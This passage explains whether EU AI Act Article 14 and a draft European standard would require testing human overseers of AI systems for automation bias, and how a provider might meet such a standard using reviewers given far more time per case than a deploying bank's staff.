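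Article 14 does not prescribe such a test. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors, but does not set any. The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these could recommend such tests.

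A draft European standard on human oversight may go further. The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses titled "Testing for automation bias", "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict". The titles don't specify a method, so they don't show whether the standard would require planted errors. Public comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, although *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of the year as the target for making the AI Act standards available.

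The final wording will matter because companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the law. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider might therefore pass by testing its system on people who have ten minutes per case, even if reviewers at the bank using it have only two.
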